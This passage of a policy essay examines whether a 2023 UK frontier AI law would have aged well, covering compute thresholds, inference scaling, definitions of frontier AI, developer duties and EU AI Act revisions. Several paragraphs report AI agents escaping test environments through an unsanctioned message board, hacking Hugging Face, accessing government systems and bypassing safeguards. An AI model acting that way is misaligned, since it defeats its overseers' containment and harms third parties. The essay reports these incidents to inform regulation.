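Even so, all the central estimates put the modern equivalent below 10²⁵, and individual models fit this pattern. Among the models whose compute MIRI could estimate with some confidence, Llama 3.1-405B was the first to reach 25 points on an index that averages ten benchmarks, in July 2024. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama. The EU threshold therefore covers the Llama model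 but misses the much stronger DeepSeek one. The scores slightly overstate the newer model's lead, because developers may have trained later models with the benchmarks in mind, but probably not by enough to reverse the order.

Efficiency does not improve at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 scale (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The gains were also much larger for big models than for small ones. The figures for frontier models are extrapolated from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude, so the exact percentages may be off. But if progress does come in jumps, Parliament could not have kept the threshold up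 to date by writing a formula into an Act. Ministers can uprate benefits by an inflation index, but nobody publishes a reliable index of algorithmic efficiency, and a threshold that automatically halved every eight months might be too low one year and too high the next.

### Bigger training runs

Developers have also used far more compute for their largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, estimates that compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

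When Biden signed the order, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had been trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The American threshold was roughly five times higher, and no known model exceeded it. The first to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, 16 months after the order. The drafters intended this delay, since they had aimed the threshold at future models. The problem comes later, when many ordinary models exceed it too.

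Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80 respectively for 2027. The projections, made in May 2025, leave out models that are neither well known nor technically important.

The EU threshold came to cover many models sooner. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10²⁵, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The AI Act applies its strictest general-purpose duties to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and 10²⁵ identified that group fairly well in early 2024. But the list still includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2,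 both from 2023, and newer models are far more capable.

The harm from this depends on who has to comply. The 33 models came from a dozen developers, nearly all of them large technology companies or well-funded AI firms. A regulator can deal with a dozen companies, and a company that has written a testing procedure for one model can reuse much of it for the next. The problem would become more serious if universities and small businesses started to train models above the threshold, which is likely to happen eventually because chips keep getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost a little over $30 million now.

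*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discussed how to keep the EU threshold up to date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the study recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. This would remove most of the older models from the list, but it would also leave efficient newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp further below the threshold.

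### More computing when a model is used

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Lawmakers could reasonably ignore it in 2023, because most chatbots used about the same small amount for every reply. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, and showed that it did better on a hard mathematics test when it had more computing time for each question.

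Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, applies this to thresholds using a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The rule draws on earlier research suggesting that multiplying inference compute by ten often improves a model's performance about as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by three to ten. Using 100 times more inference compute is two tenfold increases, which count as 1.4 tenfold increases in pre-training, or about 25 times more (10^1.4). A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶, with no change in its training compute.

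How much training compute extra inference can replace varies a great deal from task to task. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would also need a long time to think. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, but Ord noted that developers were quickly raising this limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, and Ord thought that Deep Research, a tool OpenAI built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

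Lawmakers cannot easily add inference to the total. A developer knows a model's training compute when training ends, but inference compute depends on how customers then use the model. The same model might answer a question about a recipe in a second and spend hours on a software problem. A rule that counted both kinds of compute would have to regulate particular uses of a model, which Ord thinks would be much harder than regulating the model itself. A second, lower threshold for models that can make good use of extra inference might help, but regulators would then have to decide which models qualify. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor the American one accounted for inference.

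Ord's essay is less convincing on the future of large training runs. Ord wrote it when reports from AI companies suggested that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains beyond the size of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which came out soon afterwards, used more than 20 times GPT-4's training compute. A large amount of training compute is therefore still a sign that a developer is trying to build something more capable, though it is no longer the only one.

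Reasoning models also raise a question about what counts as training. Shortly before OpenAI announced o1, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. At the time, post-training added only about 1 per cent to the total in most cases, and they thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Post-training has since become central to frontier models, although developers publish too little to show how much compute it takes. The AI Act's introductory text also counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, so the EU figure should capture at least some of the growth that a pre-training count would miss.

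### Hooker's objection and the first-filter defence

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, she argued that they are shortsighted because they ignore what happens after training and assume a stable relationship between compute and capability. In her view, more compute does not reliably mean more risk, and the relationship keeps changing. Heim and Koessler say she also warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. British ministers had made much the same claim that February.

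Hooker's prediction has held up fairly well, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the reasoning models are consistent with it. But Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They see compute as a first filter that finds the few models worth a closer look. Officials and developers then test those models, and the results determine which safety measures are necessary. Other laws work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, because platforms that large are worth checking even if some turn out to be harmless.

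If a threshold is only a filter, wrongly including a harmless model is a minor error. The developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but under the AI Act it can then try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Biden's order mostly required companies to report what they were doing, so it placed little burden on a company that was included unnecessarily.

The defence is weaker for a dangerous model below the line, because such a model never reaches the second test. Better algorithms and extra inference can both produce models like this. A filter therefore needs a way to bring in models it has missed. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could cover ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train.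 The American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, which ESM3 would have exceeded. ESM3 is weak evidence that thresholds go out of date, because a general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also have missed a specialised model of this size in 2023.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons not to regulate models only by what they can do, although dropping compute would be simpler. Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a thief may have had months to steal it. Proving that a model lacks some ability is very hard, since a different prompt may bring it out. A developer could also choose easy tests or arrange for the model to do badly.

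Another possible measure is "effective compute", which adjusts the training total for improvements in algorithms. In principle, this would keep the threshold from going out of date as they improve. But a regulator would have to choose a rate of improvement from estimates that range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, and companies would have good reason to dispute its choice.

Heim and Koessler's combination of compute and capability tests is close to what the British government outlined in February 2024. It is a reasonable answer to Hooker as long as the compute threshold used as the first filter is low enough, or someone has the power to examine models below it. The threshold itself could still go out of date.

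### Should the threshold go up or down?

Heim and Koessler's most awkward finding is that better algorithms are a reason both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. If developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, the threshold has to fall to keep covering models at that level. But a lower threshold also covers training runs that more and more people can afford, which is a reason to raise it.

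At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ by now. Using Heim and Koessler's prices, and allowing for cheaper chips since 2024, a training run of that size costs little more than $1 million, which a well-funded university department or a small start-up could afford. The regulator would then have many more developers to supervise, most of them with no safety staff, and it might reasonably want to raise the threshold again to concentrate on the largest.

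If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year throughout, they grew about 160-fold between October 2023 and December 2026. A threshold that kept up with the frontier, staying proportionally as far above these runs, would have risen from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁸. That is more than 4,000 times higher than the threshold that tracked a fixed level of ability, which also started at 10²⁶.

Whether the threshold should have risen or fallen therefore depends on the purpose of the law. If Parliament mainly wanted to know about models more capable than any before them, because nobody could predict what they would do, the threshold should have risen with the largest training runs. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would still work tolerably well for this purpose, because developers of the most capable models still use very large runs, though it would also catch a growing number of less interesting models. If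 Parliament wanted to cover every model that could, say, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the threshold should probably have fallen, and a fixed one would by now be missing models it was meant to catch.

Even for the second purpose, the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, a rate Heim and Koessler treat as an upper limit. Society may get better at defending itself, for instance if software companies use the same models to find and fix security holes before criminals exploit them. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain ability are less dangerous than they feared, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. The EU AI Act also mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to adjust its threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing lets more people afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP without changing what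 that model can do.

A law could instead set the threshold automatically, for example at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. This is one way to read the British government's phrase "dynamic thresholds", and it would keep the number of covered models small without ministers having to act. But it would also free a developer from its duties for a model once a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the developer's model was as dangerous as before. A developer planning a training run might not know whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors were doing in secret.

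Heim and Koessler think that officials should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. No parliament could pass a new Act that often, so writing the number into the main text of a 2023 Act would have been a mistake. Ministers would have needed a power to change the number, but they would also have needed to know whether the Act was meant to follow the largest models or a fixed level of danger, because in December 2026 those two aims would require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

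## Would definitions and duties written in 2023 still fit?

Besides setting a compute threshold, an Act passed in 2023 would have had to define frontier AI and set out developers' duties. Changing the threshold would not fix a badly chosen definition. The government never published a bill, so testing its prediction means reconstructing one from texts of the time. This is partly guesswork, since Parliament might have passed something better or worse than anything proposed that year.

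### What a 2023 Act might have contained

The UK government had already defined "frontier AI" in 2023, and it repeated the definition in its 2024 consultation response. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, used the term for general-purpose models at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". Officials were mainly worried about misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and about losing control of advanced systems. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same autumn, set out nine practices for developers, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information and protecting models from theft. These were suggestions for company policies, but they are the closest thing from 2023 to an official list of duties.

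Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* on 22 November 2023. It was a private member's bill, not a government one, and such bills rarely become law. According to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, it fell when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 election, and Holmes later introduced it again.

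The bill would have made ministers create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to designate an AI officer and let the auditors examine its systems. Most of the detail was missing, and lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *Artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2023) called the bill "simply a framework to produce more detailed regulations".

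The fullest proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), came from 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under the proposal, developers would assess the risks of their models, let outside experts test them, and keep monitoring them after release. Governments would collect reports from developers and protect whistleblowers. If models became dangerous enough, a developer would need a licence to release one widely, and perhaps to train one.

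Anderljung and colleagues shared some of the ministers' worry. They wrote that "premature government action could risk ossification", and wanted technically informed people to update the requirements regularly. But they concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", because a regulatory system takes a long time to build.

### Definitions that miss agents and open models

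An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so it can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. The Bletchley definition covers the model but leaves out the tools. Anderljung and colleagues explained why this is a problem by comparing a model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools. If a developer tests a model alone and a customer then connects it to new tools, the test may show little about what the combination can do.

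A small change of wording would have helped. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same definition but had "systems" where the government had written "models". An agent is a system, so it would be covered. The change would still leave open who is responsible when one company trains the model and another builds the agent.

The Holmes bill's definition of AI fits agents better. It includes software that interprets data in order to "make recommendations, predictions or decisions", and an agent that deletes a file has made a decision. The bill also names "deep or large language models" as an example of AI. Four months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had noted in a footnote that the term "large language model" was already becoming outdated, because several leading models could handle images too. The outdated term would have done little harm, because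 the bill only lists language models as something that AI "includes", and the broader definition would still have applied.

The Holmes definition is flawed because it covers nearly everything. Read literally, the clause on AI officers would apply to a bakery that used ChatGPT to write its adverts. Ministers could have exempted small firms when they wrote the regulations, and one of the bill's principles was that burdens should be proportionate. But the definition lasts well partly because it avoids the difficult task of picking out the most capable models.

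Neither definition requires a model to be public, so both can cover one that a developer uses only inside the company. But if "today's most advanced models" in the Bletchley wording include secret ones, a developer cannot know whether its own model matches its rivals' unreleased models. The test is workable only if it compares each model with those already released.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Whether the Bletchley definition covers them depends on what "today" means. If it means the date when the definition is applied, a model slightly behind the leaders is not frontier AI, whatever it can do. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) predicted that open models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier", which would put them outside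 the definition.

A drafter could have chosen either reading of "today". If it means the day the law is applied, the definition would miss dangerous models that no longer lead the field. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record a view that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If "today" means the day the Act passed, the standard stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, and the definition would soon cover far too many models, since a great many ordinary ones now exceed that level.

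Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control. These are still among the main worries in 2026. The definition also works for open-weight and internal models, because it depends on the harm a model could do rather than on who leads the field or what is on sale.

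But they admitted that it was too imprecise for a statute, because a developer needs to know before training whether the law will apply, and nobody could reliably predict which abilities a model would have. They considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous abilities, but feared that the list might be too rigid or that officials would keep adding to it.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered covering only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. If a regulator had cleared a model in 2023, anything weaker would have been exempt, and the threshold would have risen each time the regulator cleared a stronger one. But they recognised that a model can be worse in most respects and still more dangerous in one, perhaps because of a new algorithm or better data. Agents add another difficulty, since a model that was safe with the tools of 2023 may not be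 safe with those of 2026.

### Duties that begin at release

British policy in 2023 relied heavily on testing models before release. Developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the AI Safety Institute examine new models before launching them, and a cautious Parliament might have made that promise compulsory. Under a licence to deploy, a developer would similarly have had to show the regulator that a trained model met the safety standards before offering it widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

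By 2026 some of the most worrying events were happening before models were released. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described an incident from July in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A duty that began only when OpenAI released a model would not have covered agents it was still testing.

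Developers also use unreleased models for their own research. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The letter warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. A company could use an unreleased model extensively, and take considerable risks with it, without ever applying for a licence to deploy it.

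Drafters in 2023 could have read published warnings that this might happen. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies use models internally before releasing them, that thieves can steal a model before release, and that a developer might never intend to release some models. They therefore suggested a licence for development, which could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The government's own paper similarly warned, in its chapter on *Responsible capability scaling*, that even developing a high-risk system could be harmful if the system leaks, is stolen or "causes harm during internal deployment".

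It is less likely that Parliament would have acted on these warnings. Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome, and controls on private research would have been harder to justify than tests of a product. Parliament could plausibly have passed an Act that concentrated on release, which would have aged badly in this respect. This is probably the best example for the government's argument, even though the problem was foreseeable.

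Some other duties apply too late to work for open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a light risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. They proposed that developers hold back open release until it seemed safe. They also suggested basic requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the threshold compute, because somebody else could download such a model and train it past the threshold.

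### The ten gaps of 2026

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, provides a useful check on the 2023 texts. It identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and each has some counterpart in those texts. The proposals in the table below come from Anderljung and colleagues, except where it names the Holmes bill.

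| Gap identified in 2026 | Nearest proposal in 2023 | Visible in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Four levels of assessed risk, without firm boundaries | Yes, but unsolved |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Enough access for outside testers | Yes |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Third-party audits, also in the Holmes bill | Yes |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Licence to develop | Partly |
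| Safety evidence before release | Licence to deploy | Yes |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Reports of serious accidents | Yes |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Loss of licence or market access | Yes |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Delay open release until it appears safe | Yes |
| Liability and redress | A general principle in the Holmes bill | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Legal protection for people who disclose safety information | Yes |

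The need for a legal right of access to models became clear within months. In May 2024, six months after the voluntary agreement at Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were asking the government which models the AI Safety Institute had been unable to examine and whether any developers had refused. The agreement failed because it gave the Institute no way to insist on access, not because the technology changed. A 2023 Act could have given it the power to require access, which would still be useful now.

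Incident reporting and whistleblower protection have lasted well too. After the Hugging Face hack, Onwurah had to ask the minister what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns. Neither need depends on how a model works, because a developer will know things that the public does not whether it builds chatbots, agents or some new kind of system.

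Containment is the clearest example of a need that grew after 2023. People were already discussing loss of control that year, and *Frontier AI Regulation* listed evading human control as a dangerous ability, but the practical proposals for a developer's own premises mostly covered theft and risk assessment. A drafter would have needed unusual foresight to write rules for several agents coordinating their escape from a test. The committee's summary mentions agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

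Liability also became more pressing later, for commercial reasons as much as technical ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that large AI developers were free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The Holmes bill included "contestability and redress" among its principles but did not specify who would have to compensate whom.

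The table overstates how well a 2023 law would have fitted, for two reasons. First, its headings are broad, so a duty can match a heading and still fail in detail. An Act might have required "incident reporting" but defined an incident as an injury to a customer, which would have left out the Hugging Face hack. Second, most of the matches come from a research paper whose proposals no parliament was likely to adopt in full. The Holmes bill provided for audits and mentioned redress, but had nothing specific on incident reports, whistleblowers or stopping a release. If Parliament had passed it in 2023, people would now be complaining mainly about what it left out, although its AI Authority would have had the job of looking for such gaps.

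### Detailed rules or broad principles?

How long a duty lasts depends a good deal on how precise its wording is. Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, which tell developers exactly what to do, from principles, which state an aim and let developers work out how to meet it. Their example of a rule is that models "must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers those raters prefer. Their example of a principle is that AI systems "should be safe and secure".

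That method was standard for chatbots in 2023, and a minister might well have thought it sensible to require it. But a developer that found a safer method would have had to break the law or use both. Schuett and colleagues also warn that detailed rules encourage a box-ticking attitude, where a company does what the text requires and stops thinking about the risk. Detailed rules do, though, make it easy for companies, regulators and courts to tell whether a company has complied.

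Incident reporting shows what is at stake. As a rule, the duty might read:

> A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours if a model it has released causes a death or more than £1 million of damage.

As a principle, it might read:

> A developer must promptly tell the regulator about any event suggesting that its AI could seriously endanger the public.

In July 2026 the rule would not have required OpenAI to report anything, because the agents were in a test and had killed nobody. The principle almost certainly would have, because agents that escape a test and hack another company suggest a serious danger. It would not have needed amending, even if its drafters had never heard of AI agents.

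But suppose the agents had used the forbidden message board and done nothing else. Developers might disagree about whether that was a minor fault in a test or an early sign of systems evading control. The principle does not settle that question, or whether "promptly" means two days or two weeks. A cautious company might report every oddity and swamp the regulator, while a bolder one might wait for a disaster. The regulator would decide afterwards who had broken the law, which gives officials a lot of discretion over an industry they may not fully understand.

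One option between these extremes is for Parliament to put the principle in the Act and let the regulator publish examples of what to report, with a deadline for each. A list from 2023 might have covered deaths and expensive damage, and the regulator could have added escapes from test environments once these became a realistic worry. Companies could be reasonably certain about the listed events, and the general duty would still apply to anything the list had missed. Officials would need to keep the list current, but falling behind would do less damage than if the list were in the Act itself.

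Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, with a few firm rules where good practice is already clear, and becoming more specific as regulators learn. They accept that this approach assumes the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, are better at judging a company's methods than at designing them. If these assumptions are wrong, more detailed rules may be better.

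Most of these assumptions were reasonable for Britain in 2023, when the government was stressing how little anyone knew. The assumption about legal uncertainty is the weakest. Google can afford lawyers to argue about what "safe" means, but a start-up may not be able to, and cheaper training will bring more small developers under a frontier law.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. This makes broad principles risky on their own, because the companies interpreting them have a reason to choose the least demanding reading. They therefore want regulators and independent experts to monitor compliance closely, and governments to build expertise urgently. Britain made a good start on expertise with the AI Security Institute, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the Institute is not a regulator and still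 relies on voluntary cooperation. Without a regulator to enforce it, a broad duty passed in 2023 might have achieved very little even if it had stayed up to date.

The committee agrees with the ministers of 2024 that the speed of AI is a problem for legislators, and that "regulation will need to become more flexible to keep pace with technological change". But it wants the government to fill the gaps in the short and medium term, so it treats flexibility as a requirement for new law rather than a reason to delay it. It suggests, among other measures, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Like Bennett Moses's instruction to carmakers to preserve human life, this duty is so broad that it would not easily go out of date, but it would be hard to follow. The committee accepts that the duty would not be enough alone, and would combine it with targeted rules for known risks, a set of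 digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

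## What happened to the AI laws that were passed early?

While Britain waited, the European Union, the United States, California, New York and South Korea all made rules for the most capable AI models. By December 2026 several of these rules had changed, more because of elections, lobbying and late preparation than because of advances in AI. The EU has not changed its compute threshold, even though experts and governments widely consider it outdated and officials can change it without a new law.

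### The gap in the EU's 2021 proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what they were for. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, would be high-risk. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, since the same model might both rank applicants and suggest recipes, and the proposal had no rules for them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on these models before adopting the Act in 2024.

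This is the best European evidence for the British government's prediction. The EU's proposal was carefully prepared, but within about two years it lacked rules for the most important AI products on the market. If the EU had passed it unchanged in 2021, the law would have needed amending almost at once.

But the rest of the proposal remained useful. A rule about hiring software still makes sense when the software runs on a language model, and lawmakers mostly dealt with the new models by adding a chapter. They could do this fairly easily because the bill was still going through Parliament. It took more than three years to become law, so the EU corrected the text before any company had to obey it. A faster legislature would have had to make the correction after companies had paid to comply.

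### The guidelines of July 2025

The new chapter defined a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks competently, but gave no number for deciding which models qualified. The Commission supplied one in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before developers' duties began. The guidelines cover models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. Most developers of these models have only basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, because the duties for "systemic risk" start at 10²⁵ FLOP.

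Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that a working paper from earlier that year had suggested a lower figure, 10²² FLOP. The Commission consulted companies and others, then raised the figure tenfold within months, without a vote in Parliament.

The guidelines also cover when a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company would normally become responsible after using more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it. A company that cannot find out the original figure uses a third of the Act's threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a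 systemic-risk model. If the Commission changes the threshold, this fallback figure should change too.

The Commission can revise its guidelines quickly, and Orrick expects it to do so as the technology develops. But the guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and a court could disagree, so they give companies less certainty than a number in the law does.

### The threshold that nobody changed

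The 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act itself, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, a rule it makes under a power in an EU law, much as British ministers make regulations under an Act of Parliament. The European Commission's *Article 51* says the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" as technology develops. The words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission.

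The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets out the current procedure for changing the figure. The Commission consults experts, adopts the new figure and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they have no objection, the new figure can take effect sooner. They can also take this power away from the Commission. Otherwise the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

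The Commission could therefore correct the threshold in well under a year, but it appears not to have used this power by early December 2026. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision.

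In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The omnibus of July 2026 confirmed the Commission's power to change the threshold but did not change it. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

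In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that people already saw the threshold as outdated. More than 16 months later, it has not been amended. Little of this delay can be due to the amendment procedure, because the Commission has not yet started it. In the 1990s, American officials needed about a month to raise a licence level for computer exports, though their decision was easier because faster computers and commercial pressure were both reasons to raise it.

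A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a large number of models are above the EU threshold and that DeepSeek succeeded with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it. The French and German request adds another difficulty, because a higher threshold might be technically reasonable and also favour national industries, and it would be hard to tell from the number alone which reason had led to the change.

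This is fairly strong evidence that a power to amend does not guarantee an amendment, but weaker evidence of harm. Developers of some older or less capable models have to do unnecessary testing and reporting, but the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold.

### What the digital omnibus changed

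The EU did change other parts of the AI Act through an omnibus, a law that amends several existing laws at once. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and they signed it on 8 July, less than eight months after the proposal. They had a strong reason to hurry, since many of the duties they wanted to postpone were due to begin on 2 August.

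| Change | Reason lawmakers gave | Had AI changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, move from August 2026 to December 2027 | Technical standards and national authorities were late | No |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028 | The same delays | No |
| A narrower definition of a "safety component" | The old wording was unclear and could cover too much | No |
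| A weaker duty to teach staff about AI | The old duty burdened smaller companies | No |
| A ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | New tools had spread since 2024 | Yes |

The standards, technical documents that show companies how to meet the Act's requirements, were late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply with the rules before the standards were finished.

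But lawmakers' stated reasons are probably incomplete. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* refers to "intense lobbying" for a delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. These pressures could have caused the same delay even if AI had not advanced.

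The EU's AI Act already listed prohibited uses of AI and required the Commission to keep the list under review. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, which made the gap in the list obvious. Lawmakers added a ban on such images to a bill that was already in progress because of other people's complaints. The ban applied less than a year after the scandal, which is fast for the EU, but the bill's existing timetable helped.

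Critics disagree about whether the omnibus shows that the EU can adapt. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic, and that the EU gained time without reducing excessive demands on high-risk systems. Philipp Trein, in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, calls the EU's framework so heavy and politically difficult that it is hard to adjust to evidence. The omnibus weakens the claim that the framework is hard to change, because lawmakers changed dozens of provisions in less than eight months. It better supports the claim that the framework responds poorly to evidence, because an approaching deadline and complaints about costs influenced lawmakers more than information about what AI could do.

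The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

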